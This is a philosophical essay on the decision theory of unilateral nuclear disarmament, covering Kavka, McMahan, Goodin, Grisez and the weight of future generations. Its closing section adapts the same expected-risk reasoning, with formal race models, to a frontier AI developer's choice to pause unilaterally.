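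McMahan's own concession concerns the opposite extreme, where domination after disarming is close to certain. He writes that it might then be rational to keep deterrence even if disarming did not raise the chance of domination by significantly more than it lowered the chance of war. But since he also thinks domination is unlikely under deterrence, this case could arise only if war were very likely under deterrence. For example, deterrence might carry an 85% chance of war and a 5% chance of domination, while disarming carried no chance of war and a 98% chance of domination. The chance of avoiding both would then be 10% under deterrence and 2% after disarming.

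Kavka concedes that a country with an 85% chance of war should try to make the disaster smaller, which supports the opposite choice in the same case. He seems right, because raising the chance of avoiding disaster by eight percentage points is too small a gain to justify an 85% chance of nuclear war, unless domination is nearly as bad as war.

### Whether anyone can estimate the chances

Other philosophers objected to making these comparisons at all. Kenny argues that the phrase "risk of war" is misleading because it makes war sound like a storm or a flood. It takes two sides to fight a nuclear war, so the risk depends partly on what the West decides to do. He thinks people show a kind of bad faith when they treat their own future decisions as dangers that might befall them. He compares them to a married man who says he wants to end an affair but keeps going to places where he is likely to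 meet his lover.

Kenny admits that the matter is less simple for governments, because the administration that launches the missiles may not be the one that installed them. This weakens his objection a good deal, because voters in 1985 could not decide what a president would do in 2005 and so had good reason to treat that president's choice as uncertain.

Kenny also compares the choice to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because they risk an infinite loss if they wrongly disbelieve and lose very little if they wrongly believe. Kenny grants that nuclear devastation would not be an infinite loss, but he thinks it would be so much worse than Soviet domination that a country should avoid the policy that could lead to it, whatever the probabilities.

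This is maximin again, and it has the same weakness, because it works only if disarming completely removes the danger of devastation. It is also hard to reconcile with the start of Kenny's own chapter, where he writes that people comparing two dangers must consider both how likely and how bad each one is.

Lackey, who preferred to argue against bad estimates, replied that both sides want to prevent nuclear war, so Kenny should have compared how likely each policy was to prevent it.

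Lackey's approach is better because evidence can show that an estimate is too high or too low even when it cannot supply an exact figure. For example, later revelations about Soviet weapons in Cuba make Bundy's estimate of one in 100 for the missile crisis look too low. The poor record of nuclear threats makes it hard to believe that disarming would almost certainly have led to domination.

The choice of rule determines how far such evidence has to move an estimate. In the first example, with war ten times as bad as domination, disarming has the better expected value if the chance of domination after disarming is below 31%. Under Kavka's rule, disarming is the better choice only if that chance is below 4%. An opponent of deterrence might plausibly argue that the chance is below 31%, but would find it much harder to show that it is below 4%.

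In *Nuclear disarmament as a moral certainty*, an essay written in the 1980s, Goodin (2010) argues that nobody should rely on probabilities here. He describes deterrence as "playing the odds without knowing the odds" and rejects three possible sources for the probabilities. Thirty-five years without nuclear war were too few to give a useful frequency. The many theories about how wars start gave different answers, and none was clearly the best. Personal judgement was unreliable too, because psychologists had found that people judge probabilities badly and are too confident in their guesses.

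Goodin is more doubtful than Kavka, because he thinks people cannot reliably rank the chances either. Some theories implied that cruise missiles or missile defences made nuclear war more likely, while others implied the opposite, and he saw no sound way to choose between them. Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* suggests that the rational response to a possible catastrophe may depend on whether people have numerical probabilities, only comparisons of likelihood, or neither. Kavka's rule requires comparisons, so if Goodin is right that people have neither, they cannot use the rule any more than they can use expected value.

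Goodin instead asks only whether an outcome is impossible, possible or certain. He argues that when probabilities are unreliable but judgements about what is possible are reliable, people should try to make terrible outcomes impossible. He thinks a superpower can do this by disarming alone and keeping only defensive conventional forces. He sees no credible way that a minimally rational rival with normal political aims would launch an all-out nuclear attack on such a country, because a conqueror does not want to destroy what it hopes to gain.

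Goodin limits the claim to a world with two nuclear superpowers and to all-out nuclear war. He accepts that the remaining superpower might use a few nuclear weapons to support its threats or to stop the other from rearming.

Lackey objected that by this reasoning people would have to remove every potentially lethal object from their homes to make murder impossible there. Goodin answered that we have enough experience with carving knives to estimate reliably how often people use them to kill, but no comparable experience with nuclear weapons.

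The historian Marc Trachtenberg raised a more damaging objection. He thought the United States would almost certainly have dropped every atomic bomb it had on the Soviet Union if war had broken out around 1950, when it was far ahead in atomic weapons. Goodin replied that the Americans planned to do so only if the Soviets overwhelmed Western Europe with conventional forces, and that a disarmed superpower with purely defensive forces would give its rival no such reason to use nuclear weapons.

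That reply may well be correct, but it is a judgement about how Soviet leaders would behave in a situation that had never arisen. Goodin distrusts such judgements when other people express them as probabilities. If the chance of an all-out attack on a disarmed country is very small but not zero, disarming doesn't make all-out war impossible, and his method no longer favours disarmament. He would then have to argue that a very small chance is better than a larger one, which is an argument about probabilities.

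### Whether war and domination share a scale

Finnis, Boyle and Grisez condemned deterrence because it threatens innocent people. They also denied that anyone could weigh its consequences against those of disarming. Grisez (1982) developed this argument with Boyle's help in *The Moral Implications of a Nuclear Deterrent*, writing that people have "no common scale" for comparing life under Soviet rule with death in a nuclear war. In his view, people who claim to have found the lesser evil chose first and called their choice the lesser evil afterwards.

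If he is right, nobody can say that nuclear war is eight or ten times as bad as domination, and the expected values in the first table are meaningless. Maximin has the same problem if people can't say which outcome is worse. Kavka's Disaster Avoidance Principle is less exposed to this objection, because a person who uses it only has to decide that war and domination are both disasters. It depends more than the other rules on ranking the options by their total chance of disaster.

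There may be no exact ratio between the harm of nuclear war and the harm of losing political freedom, but people can often compare two evils without one. Kenny points out that the people of Warsaw already lived under the kind of rule the West feared, and asks whether anyone believes they wanted the West to end their suffering with a nuclear bomb, even in the worst days of martial law. Someone who thinks they didn't has ranked the two outcomes for one city. If that person is also confident that a two-sided war would be at least twenty times as bad as domination, the expected harm in the first example is at least 101 units with deterrence and 70 after disarming. Disarming is also better at any higher ratio, so that person doesn't need an exact one.

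Grisez expected that if the United States dismantled its strategic deterrent, the Soviet Union would reduce it and other Western nations to puppet states. According to The New York Review of Books, the book he published with Finnis and Boyle in 1987 was almost as pessimistic. They thought the West could hope at best for Finland's position and might share the fate of Poland or Czechoslovakia. They still wanted it to give up the deterrent, because they believed that nothing could justify an intention to kill the innocent. Grisez therefore did not need a scale for comparing outcomes to reach his conclusion.

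## McMahan's argument and the weight of future generations

In "Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations", which he wrote in the spring of 1983 and published in 1986, McMahan compares nuclear war with Soviet domination without putting an exact figure on either. His argument has seven steps:

1. Nuclear war would be worse than Soviet domination for future generations, for people in the countries that fought the war, and for everyone else alive at the time.
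2. It is therefore considerably more important to prevent nuclear war than to prevent Soviet domination.
3. Deterrence will probably prevent Soviet domination, but it carries a significant chance of nuclear war, even within 30 years.
4. If the United States switched to nonnuclear defence, war would become less likely and domination more likely. The rise in the chance of domination would not be significantly greater than the fall in the chance of war.
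5. The other bad effects of the switch, even when added to the greater chance of domination, would not outweigh the lower chance of war.
6. One policy is better than another if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a significantly less bad outcome more likely. This holds only if the rise is not significantly greater than the fall, and if other bad effects do not tip the balance.
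7. Disarming alone, combined with nonnuclear defence, is therefore better than the existing policy of deterrence.

McMahan aimed the argument at the United States because his readers had more influence there, but he thought it applied to the Soviet Union too.

### What step 6 requires

To compare expected values, one has to know how many times worse war is than domination. Step 6 requires only the judgement that war is significantly worse. Suppose that disarming lowers the chance of war by *f* and raises the chance of domination by *d*, and that war is *k* times as bad as domination. If nothing else changes, disarming has the lower expected harm when

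*d* < *k* × *f*

The table shows the rise in the chance of domination at which the two policies break even.

| How many times as bad war is | If the chance of war falls by 2 points | If the chance of war falls by 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 points | 0.75 points |
| 5 | 10 points | 2.5 points |
| 20 | 40 points | 10 points |
| 50 | 100 points | 25 points |

McMahan does not define "significantly greater". If he means more than 1.5 times as great, anyone who thinks war is more than 1.5 times as bad as domination can accept step 6 without knowing whether the ratio is 2 or 200. This partly answers Grisez, who denied that war and domination share a common scale, although he would have rejected the rough ranking too.

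Step 6 and Kavka's Disaster Avoidance Principle also lead to the same choice more often than the dispute between McMahan and Kavka suggests. If disarming lowers the chance of war by two percentage points and raises the chance of domination by one, the total chance of disaster falls, so Kavka's principle also favours disarming. The two principles conflict only when the rise is slightly larger than the fall. In other cases, McMahan and Kavka disagree only about the probabilities.

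The condition about other bad effects is harder to meet without figures. Suppose that disarming lowers the chance of nuclear war and raises the chance of domination by two percentage points each, and that it also makes a conventional war, half as bad as domination, five percentage points more likely. If domination counts as one unit of harm, disarming adds 0.045 units of expected harm (0.02 + 0.05 × 0.5). It removes 0.04 units if nuclear war is twice as bad as domination, and 0.2 units if it is ten times as bad. McMahan mentions other benefits of disarming, such as less nuclear waste and less danger to civil liberties, but these are small compared with a war in Europe.

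Step 6 is weakest if war is unlikely because, as McMahan admits, disarming can then reduce the chance of war only slightly. The nuclear experts put that chance at roughly 1.5% over 30 years. At that figure, step 6 would not support disarming if it raised the chance of domination by much more than 1.5 percentage points, even if it eliminated the danger of war.

Expected value is more favourable to disarming in this case. A rise of 6 points is acceptable if war is more than four times as bad as domination, and a rise of 40 points if war is more than about 27 times as bad. McMahan recognises that the more important it is to prevent war, the larger the rise people should accept, but he does not use this in step 6. If war is unlikely, he would do better to argue from expected value and defend the claim that war is many times as bad as domination.

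### War and domination for the living

People in the West long argued about whether it was better to be "red" or dead. McMahan thinks this question is too narrow, because it concerns one person's preference or at most one country's fate. A nuclear war would also kill people in enemy and neutral countries and affect everyone who lived later. Kenny doubts that many people would rather be the victims of a nuclear attack than live under Russian rule, though he would not contradict a man who said he felt that way.

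McMahan expects that a nuclear war would kill most people in the United States and its allies. Most people who lived under Soviet rule found their lives worth living, and he thinks most Westerners would too. He also argues from liberty that a person who preferred death to Soviet rule could still choose it, whereas a nuclear war would kill people who wanted to live. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks life under Soviet rule would be worse than death. It is weaker against someone who would go on living but values political freedom for its own sake, because being able to choose death would not restore that freedom.

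War would not preserve freedom for the survivors either. McMahan cites the historian Michael Howard, who thought that any government that emerged from the ruins would have to be authoritarian. McMahan expects much the same in neutral countries, even if the war killed few people there. He also suggests that for many of the world's people, Soviet domination might be no worse than the governments they already had. He asks whether one would rather be a dissident in 1980s Poland or in Iran under the Shah.

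Poland is a favourable example of Soviet rule. The Soviet government killed millions of people through famine and terror in the 1930s, and it might have returned to such methods if it had met resistance all over the world. If a two-sided war killed most people in both alliances, one can easily defend calling it 10 or 20 times as bad as worldwide Soviet rule. A ratio in the thousands is much harder to defend if only living people count, because worldwide Soviet rule would also be a very great harm.

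### The case for counting future people

McMahan thinks the ratio is higher once future generations count, mainly because a nuclear war could lead to human extinction. When he wrote the paper, most scientists seemed to think this unlikely. He later added a note that the theory of nuclear winter had made extinction look much more probable. But Rendall (2007), in *Nuclear Weapons and Intergenerational Exploitation*, reports that research in the 1990s indicated that even a catastrophic war would probably not kill everyone. McMahan's claim does not depend entirely on extinction, since a large war that humanity survived would still leave fewer people, with worse lives.

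In January 1983 the columnist David Watt wrote in *The Times* that people who think the risks of deterrence worth taking for themselves need not hesitate to take them for their descendants. One argument for this is that if deterrence fails and everyone dies, the descendants never exist and so lose nothing, whereas if the West disarms and the Soviets take over, the descendants exist and have to live under Soviet rule. Concern for future people would then be a reason to keep deterrence.

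McMahan takes his answer from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. If the Soviets dominated the world, different people would meet and marry, and even the same couples would conceive at different times and so have different children. Eventually, everyone alive would be someone who would not have existed without Soviet domination. If their lives were worth living, they could not say that Soviet domination had made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. Any reason to spare them Soviet rule must therefore be impersonal, meaning that it concerns how good the future is, not what happens to particular people. McMahan argues that from an impersonal point of view it must matter more that future generations exist than that they escape Soviet rule, especially since Soviet rule could not be expected to last forever.

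Parfit's point defeats the claim that domination would wrong future people while extinction would not, but it doesn't show that extinction is worse. Someone could believe on impersonal grounds that whoever exists should live well, and still see no value in there being more people. McMahan therefore also needs to give a reason to bring people into existence.

McMahan starts from the judgement, which almost everyone shares, that it is wrong to create a person whose life would be worse than no life at all. The best explanation, he argues, is that this would be bad for that person. If so, creating a person with a good life is good for that person. People have a moral reason to benefit others as well as not to harm them, so they have some reason to create good lives. Part of the reason to prevent extinction is then that an enormous number of people could have the benefit of living.

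A natural objection is that an act cannot be wrong unless it is bad for someone, a rule McMahan calls the Complainant Requirement. Under this rule, it can be wrong to have a miserable child, who is a victim, but not to forgo having a happy child, since no one is harmed. McMahan rejects the rule with another example from Parfit, in which a society adopts a policy that makes life slightly better for people now alive but much worse in the distant future. The policy also changes who is born, so the people who live in that poorer future would not otherwise have existed. Adopting the policy seems clearly wrong, even though these people have lives worth living and it is not worse for them or anyone else.

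This example is a convincing objection to the rule, and it shows that an act can be wrong without a victim. But both of the futures it compares contain people, so it does not show that failing to create people is wrong.

McMahan also accepts that the reason to create good lives can't fully explain why extinction would be so bad. He compares extinction with a decision not to settle a second planet when doing so would have doubled the number of future people. Each would prevent about the same number of lives, but extinction seems far worse. He explains the difference by extinction's effects on living people and on human culture. People count on later generations to continue their projects, and much of what they do would lose its meaning without them. Extinction would also end the development of human culture, whose continuation McMahan thinks may be valuable in itself. Only the point about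 culture adds to the weight of future generations, since the harms to living people already include their distress.

### Objections from population ethics

Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, agrees with McMahan that people who might exist matter for their own sake and that a good life benefits the person who has it. But Roberts holds that a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome. A miserable child's suffering therefore counts against the outcome in which the child exists, while the loss to a child who would have been happy but never exists has no moral weight.

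McMahan replies, as Roberts describes it, with a case in which we could populate a distant planet. Most of its people would have good lives, and a much smaller number would have bad ones. If only the bad lives count, it would be wrong to populate the planet, which is hard to believe. Roberts answers that populating it would be permissible, because each possible person has a much better chance of a good life than of a bad one. Parents may likewise take a small risk with a child's welfare for a large and likely gain.

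This answer explains why people are permitted to continue the human race, but it gives them no reason to. Roberts even ranks a planet with some miserable inhabitants below an empty one. Anyone who accepts that ranking can still condemn nuclear war for what it does to people who exist, but not for preventing others from existing.

Other philosophers hold that adding a good life makes the world neither better nor worse. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, argues that they need not welcome extinction but may have trouble calling it bad. Suppose that in one world a single person has a welfare of 5. In a second world, that person has 6 and a new person has 1. In a third, both have 5. The third world is better than the second because it is equal and has a higher total. But if adding a good life never improves the world, the third is not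 better than the first. So the second can't be better than the first either, even though the original person has gained a point.

The value of culture could disappear in the same way. Human survival would preserve culture, but it would also add billions of people, and the neutral value of their lives might cancel out the gain. McMahan therefore can't simply rely on culture instead if his argument about creating good lives fails.

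In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) rejects both considerations on contractualist grounds, judging acts by principles that people could justify to one another. On this view, extinction can be wrong because existing people would suffer, die or face psychological trauma, but not because others would never be born or because civilisation would end. The ratio between war and domination would then be much closer to the 10 or 20 that the harm to living people supports.

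McMahan's later position is more cautious. McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, still holds that there is a reason to create good lives, but considers it weaker than the reason to give an equal benefit to someone who exists anyway. McMahan (2013), in *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives*, admits that even a weak reason might make it better to create a person who will live for 80 years than to save someone who would live only two more, a conclusion few people would accept.

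In another 2024 paper, which Roberts quotes, McMahan describes a dilemma. If the reason to create good lives is weak, the reason to avoid extinction is weaker than many people believe. If the reason to create good lives is strong, people have a duty to have children far more often than most of them will accept.

### Enormous and infinite stakes

The dilemma weakens the argument about nuclear war less than it seems to, because so many lives may be at stake. *Is nuclear deterrence worth extinction risk?* uses an estimate of 10 million billion future people, which it calls conservative. Suppose that deterrence carries a 1.5% chance of a two-sided war and that such a war has a one in 1,000 chance of causing extinction. The chance of extinction is then 1.5 in 100,000, or an expected loss of 150 billion future lives. If the war would kill 150 million people now alive, the expected loss of present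 lives is only 2.25 million.

Even if the reason to create a good life is only a thousandth as strong as the reason to save one, future lives still count for as much as 150 million expected deaths. The important disagreement is therefore whether unborn people count at all. On Roberts's view, they add nothing to the comparison. But if they count even slightly, and if it is right to add up their lives in this way, they determine its result.

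McMahan treats the quality of life and the number of lives as separate values and denies that there is one correct way to trade them off. He does this to avoid what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a huge population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. His view is more plausible than simply adding up lives, but it leaves him without a figure for how much worse extinction is than domination.

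The large number of possible future people can also favour deterrence. Suppose that disarming removes the 1.5 in 100,000 chance of extinction but raises the chance of Soviet domination by six percentage points, and that permanent domination would destroy half the value of the future. The two policies then break even if domination has a one in 2,000 chance of becoming permanent (0.06 × 0.0005 × 0.5 = 0.000015). If the chance is higher, deterrence is better. McMahan was right that Soviet rule could not be expected to last forever, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. But a world government with no rivals might have lasted longer, and nobody could have known whether its chance of becoming permanent was one in 2,000 or one in 20,000.

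The political scientist Joseph Nye objected that life is not the only thing worth handing down. *The Myth of Just Nuclear Deterrence* (Rohlfing 2023) describes Nye's basic principle as a duty to give future generations roughly equal access to important values, including equal chances of survival. Rendall replies that political ideals rarely last as long as the damage from a nuclear war might. He asks whether Crusaders with nuclear weapons would have been entitled to risk a holocaust to keep Jerusalem Christian. Few people today would think so, and people five centuries from now may care just as little about who governed the United States in 1990.

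That is a good reason not to put temporary losses of freedom on the same level as extinction, but not a reason to dismiss a tyranny that might never end. Rendall makes a related exception for a country whose enemies want to exterminate its people. He thinks the country might be justified in building a small nuclear arsenal if that were the only way to stop them.

Disarming could also lead to extinction through rearmament. Rendall warns that countries that had given up nuclear weapons might race to rebuild them in a crisis, when they would have poor control over the new weapons and be tempted to strike before the other side was ready. He is discussing disarmament by agreement, but the danger also arises if one country disarms alone, and McMahan relies on the prospect of American rearmament to discourage Soviet blackmail. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a Soviet threat leads the United States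 to rearm, and a 20% chance that this ends in a two-sided war as large as the one that deterrence risks. The chance of such a war is then 2% after disarming and 1.5% under deterrence. Disarming therefore carries the higher risk of extinction, and the enormous number of future lives counts in favour of deterrence.

Treating extinction as an infinite harm makes the problem worse. Schell (1982), in *The fate of the Earth*, argued that the risk of extinction may be fractional but "a fraction of infinity is still infinity". He concluded that people must treat the possibility of extinction in a nuclear war as if it were a certainty. But if any chance of extinction has an infinite expected harm, both policies have an infinite expected harm unless one of them reduces the chance to exactly zero. American disarmament would not have done that, because the Soviet Union would still have had thousands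 of warheads, and Britain, France and China would still have had theirs.

Nelson (2009), in *Nuclear Disarmament*, proposes a solution for the related case of worldwide disarmament: prefer the policy with the longer expected time before the catastrophe. This restores a ranking, but every lesser harm then matters only as a tie-breaker. If the yearly chance of extinction is one in 100,000, the expected wait is 100,000 years. By this rule, a policy that lengthened the wait by one year would be better even if it guaranteed Soviet domination of the world. Roberts describes a similar "fanatical conclusion", that it could be right to make everyone's life much worse for the tiniest chance that humanity survives forever.

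McMahan's case is therefore more convincing if he gives future generations great but limited weight. If war is 50 times as bad as domination, a fall of 1.5 percentage points in the chance of war justifies a rise of up to 75 percentage points in the chance of domination. Someone who accepts that ratio need not worry about a one in 2,000 chance of permanent tyranny, unless such a tyranny would be thousands of times as bad as an ordinary period of Soviet rule.

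### A smaller step first

Even if all seven steps are correct, another policy might be better than disarming. McMahan suggests that minimal deterrence, which means keeping only the smallest arsenal sure to deter a nuclear attack, might be better than the existing policy in some respects and worse in none. He thinks it would make nuclear war less likely and would certainly make a war less likely to end in extinction. If the remaining weapons could survive an attack and allow several rounds of retaliation, minimal deterrence might not make blackmail easier.

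The option of minimal deterrence weakens the future-generations argument for complete disarmament. That argument justifies accepting a greater risk of domination to lower the risk of extinction. If cutting to a small arsenal removes most of the extinction risk that deterrence creates, disarming completely would remove only a little more, and the country would lose its protection against blackmail. How much risk the United States would have removed by cutting to a small arsenal depended partly on the Soviets, whose missiles could still have set hundreds of cities on fire.

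Rendall, who gives future generations at least as much weight as McMahan does, recommends that countries with large arsenals keep only a minimum deterrent, around 200 warheads each for Russia and the United States. He would prefer them to give up nuclear weapons altogether, but doubts they could be relied on not to rebuild their arsenals. He thinks countries that have never had nuclear weapons should not acquire them, even if this makes them more likely to suffer blackmail or conquest.

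McMahan recommends minimal deterrence at least as an interim policy, and regards it as an essential step before full disarmament. If the United States cut its arsenal on its own, it could see how the Soviets reacted before it gave up its last weapons. A hostile reaction would do far less harm at that stage than after full disarmament, because the United States could still retaliate.

How much the United States would learn depends on how differently a peaceful and an aggressive Soviet government would behave. Suppose the Americans think the two are equally likely, and that a peaceful government would respond with cuts of its own 60% of the time and an aggressive one 20% of the time. If the Soviets make cuts, the chance that they are peaceful rises from 50% to 75%. If they do not, it falls to 33%. Either result is useful but inconclusive. An aggressive government would also have a reason to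 make cuts if it hoped the Americans would go on to disarm completely.

The test would also leave out the most important case, a United States with no nuclear weapons. If the Soviets made no threats against a United States with a few submarines, they might have had no wish to, or might have feared that the submarines would destroy Moscow.

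## The same calculation for an AI developer that pauses

A company that builds frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of its time, faces a similar choice if it considers pausing while its competitors continue. Many people fear that such AI will escape human control and do irreversible harm, perhaps even causing human extinction.

In a unilateral pause, one developer stops building more capable models while its rivals remain free to continue. The effect depends heavily on whether those rivals also pause, carry on or speed up. Lackey, Kavka and McMahan wrote about nuclear weapons, so the table's matches between their arguments and an AI pause are an analogy, not a published finding.

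| Nuclear case | Closest AI counterpart | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping nuclear deterrence | Continuing to build more capable models | Having such models does not deter rivals from building their own |
| Unilateral nuclear disarmament | Unilateral pause | The developer keeps its existing models and can start again |
| Two-sided nuclear war | AI catastrophe | One developer can cause it alone |
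| One-sided nuclear attack | None | A rival's AI would endanger everyone, not just the developer that paused |
| Soviet domination | A less careful rival in the lead | Much of the harm is that a catastrophe becomes more likely |

Kavka simplified his comparison by ignoring every nuclear power except the two superpowers. This simplification is harder to justify for AI because several companies compete, and if one pauses, another might pause too while a third speeds up. Kavka also compared disarming with a minimum deterrent, which he thought far better than the superpowers' actual policies. By the same reasoning, a developer should compare pausing with the most careful way of continuing, not only with continuing at full speed.

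### A rival can cause the whole catastrophe

Lackey estimates that an attack on a disarmed country would be a fifteenth as deadly as a two-sided war. On that estimate, a country could accept up to a 15% chance of attack to remove a 1% chance of war. An AI developer that pauses gets no such reduction in harm, because a rival's AI that escaped human control could be just as destructive as its own. A pause is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the total chance of an AI catastrophe.

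A developer that accounts for a quarter of the danger from AI can remove at most a quarter of it by pausing, unless its rivals become safer too. McMahan, by contrast, could argue that American disarmament would remove nearly all the danger of a war between the superpowers.

### The break-even point for a pause

The next table adapts the four nuclear outcomes to a developer's choice. The percentages are invented and cover a fixed period, such as ten years, during which the developer stays paused.

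| Outcome | Harm | Chance if the developer continues | Chance if it pauses alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from the developer's AI | *C* | 3% | Close to zero |
| Catastrophe from a rival's AI | *C* | 10% | 5% if the rivals follow, 10% + *x* if they do not |
| A less careful rival in the lead, without a catastrophe | *L* | *l* | *l* + *d* |
| None of these | 0 | The remainder | The remainder |

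Lackey began by leaving Soviet domination out of his count, and the third row can wait in the same way. The first two outcomes are equally harmful, so only their total probability matters. Let *c* be the risk the developer removes by pausing, *q* the chance that its rivals follow, and *g* the amount by which their risk then falls. If they do not follow, their risk rises by *x*. A pause lowers the total risk when

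*x* < (*c* + *q* × *g*) / (1 − *q*)

In the example, *c* is 3 points, *q* is 20% and *g* is 5 points. The pause saves 3 points for certain and an average of 1 more (0.2 × 5) because the rivals might follow. There is an 80% chance they do not follow, so the break-even value of *x* is 4 / 0.8, or 5 points.

| Rise in the rivals' risk if they do not follow | Total risk if the developer continues | Total risk if it pauses | Lower risk |
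|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 points | 13% | 11% | Pausing |
| 5 points | 13% | 13% | Neither |
| 6 points | 13% | 13.8% | Continuing |

Adding the risks slightly overstates the total, because it double-counts the cases where both catastrophes happen. If the risks are independent, 3% and 10% combine to 12.7% rather than 13%. The error is harmless here but would be serious if the risks were large.

The break-even point depends heavily on the chance that the rivals also pause. It falls to 3 points if they certainly won't, and rises to 11 if there is an even chance that they will. A developer that expects its rivals to carry on therefore needs to be fairly sure that they won't become much more dangerous. That could happen if the developer's staff, investors and customers moved to a less careful company. The rivals might also become less dangerous, because they would have less reason to hurry and nobody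 ahead of them to copy.

### Kavka's rule and McMahan's step 6

If an AI catastrophe is the only outcome that counts as a disaster, Kavka's Disaster Avoidance Principle favours the same choice as expected value. It favours pausing when *x* is 2.5 and continuing when *x* is 6. Maximin favours neither, since a catastrophe is possible either way.

The third row of the table can change this. Suppose a rival with a commanding lead might use it to seize lasting power, which would be a second, lesser disaster. The chance of such a seizure is 5% if the developer continues and 8% if it pauses. When *x* is 2.5, the total chance of disaster is 18% if the developer continues (13 + 5) and 19% if it pauses (11 + 8), so Kavka's rule favours continuing. Expected value still favours pausing if a catastrophe is more than 1.5 times as bad as the seizure of power.

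In the same case, pausing makes a catastrophe 2 percentage points less likely and a seizure of power 3 points more likely. McMahan's step 6 supports pausing if a 3-point rise is not "significantly greater" than a 2-point fall. If the rise were 10 points, step 6 would support neither pausing nor continuing, because it specifies only when a policy is better, not when it is worse.

When *x* is 6, pausing makes both disasters more likely, so both principles favour continuing.

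Kavka and McMahan wanted principles that people could use without reliable figures, which is harder in the AI case. Someone might be confident that American disarmament would make nuclear war less likely without knowing by how much. But whether a unilateral pause raises or lowers the risk depends on *x*. A person who can only rank the separate risks may know that the rivals are more dangerous than the developer, but cannot tell from this whether a pause would help, so neither principle yields an answer.

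### Models of AI races

Formal models of AI races show what *x* and *q* might depend on. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes an early one. Each team has a certain ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team whose ability minus safety is highest builds the first AI. The chance of disaster then depends only on the winner's safety, and is 30% if that safety is 0.7.

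In the simplest version, no team knows its own ability or any other team's. If abilities range from 0 to 1 and every team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster, the chance of disaster is 80% with five teams and 75% with four. If they think a rival's success would be only half as bad, the chances are 60% and 50%. Armstrong and colleagues did not model a pause, but a developer that stopped for good would leave one fewer team, which lowers the chance of disaster in this version.

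When the teams know one another's abilities, a pause by the leader can raise the risk of disaster even where a pause by its closest follower would lower it. The most able team wins, and the larger its lead over the second, the more safely it can work and still win. Suppose three teams that consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster have abilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. By the model's formula, the winner's safety equals its lead of 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. If the second team drops out, the lead grows to 0.4 and the chance falls to 60%. If the first team drops out, the new winner has a lead of only 0.1 and the chance rises to 90%.

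*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also makes the risk of disaster depend only on the more advanced firm's technology, and the risk grows as that technology advances. Its two firms advance at the same speed, so if one stops and the other goes on, the danger is as great as before. In the worked example, pausing would then remove 0 points instead of 3, and the break-even value of *x* would fall from 5 points to 1.25 (0.2 × 5 / 0.8). A pause would help only by getting the other firm to stop.

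Fudenberg and Koh find that this can work. A firm continues whatever its rival does when the danger is low compared with the profit from going further, but once the danger is high enough, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. If both can see immediately when the other has stopped, neither goes past a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster, although each would have preferred that both stop.

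Trust also matters in the model. If a firm suspects strongly enough that its rival will never stop, disaster is certain. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can make the outcome worse, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

A similar dispute concerns whether governments are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, or a trust dilemma, where each would stop if it were confident that the other would. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that Katzke and Futerman, among others, see the race between states as a trust dilemma. If companies are in a trust dilemma too, a visible pause could raise *q*, but if they are in a prisoner's dilemma, *q* is close to zero unless something changes their incentives.

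*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) contains the closest published counterpart to *x*. In its model, three equal companies each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A company that reaches more capable AI sooner has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company ruins all three. When they race, each spends half its computing power on this research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats it as an illustration rather than an estimate.

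If one company cuts this research almost to zero, the other two cut theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. By the model's formula, it would fall to about 61% if the other two did not react, so their cuts account for only about 4 points of the 18-point drop. In this case *x* is negative but small. If all three companies cut their research almost to zero, the risk would fall to 6%. If the first company acts alone but cuts its research only to 10% of its computing power, the risk falls to 68%.

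In Gan's model, whether rivals slow down or speed up in response to a small amount of restraint depends on the size of the prize and the number of companies. With three companies, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each company is worth without it, and speed up if it is worth less. With four companies, the threshold rises to eight times. Speeding up is therefore a more realistic worry in a crowded industry.

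These models differ on whether one company's pause reduces the danger by itself. Gan adds up the danger from each company, as the worked example does, while Fudenberg and Koh count only the leader's. Gan's approach seems better for accidents that could happen at any laboratory with advanced models. Fudenberg and Koh's is better if the danger comes from crossing an unknown threshold, because the first company to cross it determines the outcome for everyone. In their model, a company that is well behind reduces the danger by almost nothing when it pauses.

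### A pause that can end

A developer can stop for a few months, see what its rivals do and start again if they speed up, without committing itself for ten years. McMahan recommended cutting to a small arsenal first for a similar reason. But a country that rebuilt its arsenal after complete disarmament might have provoked a Soviet strike. A company that resumes work faces no comparable danger, although it may have lost staff and customers.

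This option can reverse the result of the worked example when *x* is 6. Suppose the developer pauses for an eighth of the period and the rivals' response is clear by then. It stays paused if they follow, which makes the total risk 5%, and resumes if they do not. If it resumes, its own risk is 2.625% instead of 3%, and the rivals' risk is 10.75% instead of 16%, assuming their added risk builds up evenly. With a 20% chance that they follow, the expected total is 11.7%, compared with 13% for continuing and 13.8% for a pause that lasts the whole period.

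A short pause is weak because rivals can wait for it to end. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that stops can never restart, so its rival knows the stop is permanent. If the prospect of an early restart cut the chance that rivals follow from 20% to 5%, the expected total would be almost 13%, and the short pause would achieve almost nothing. A developer might do better to announce in advance that it will stay paused as long as its rivals do.

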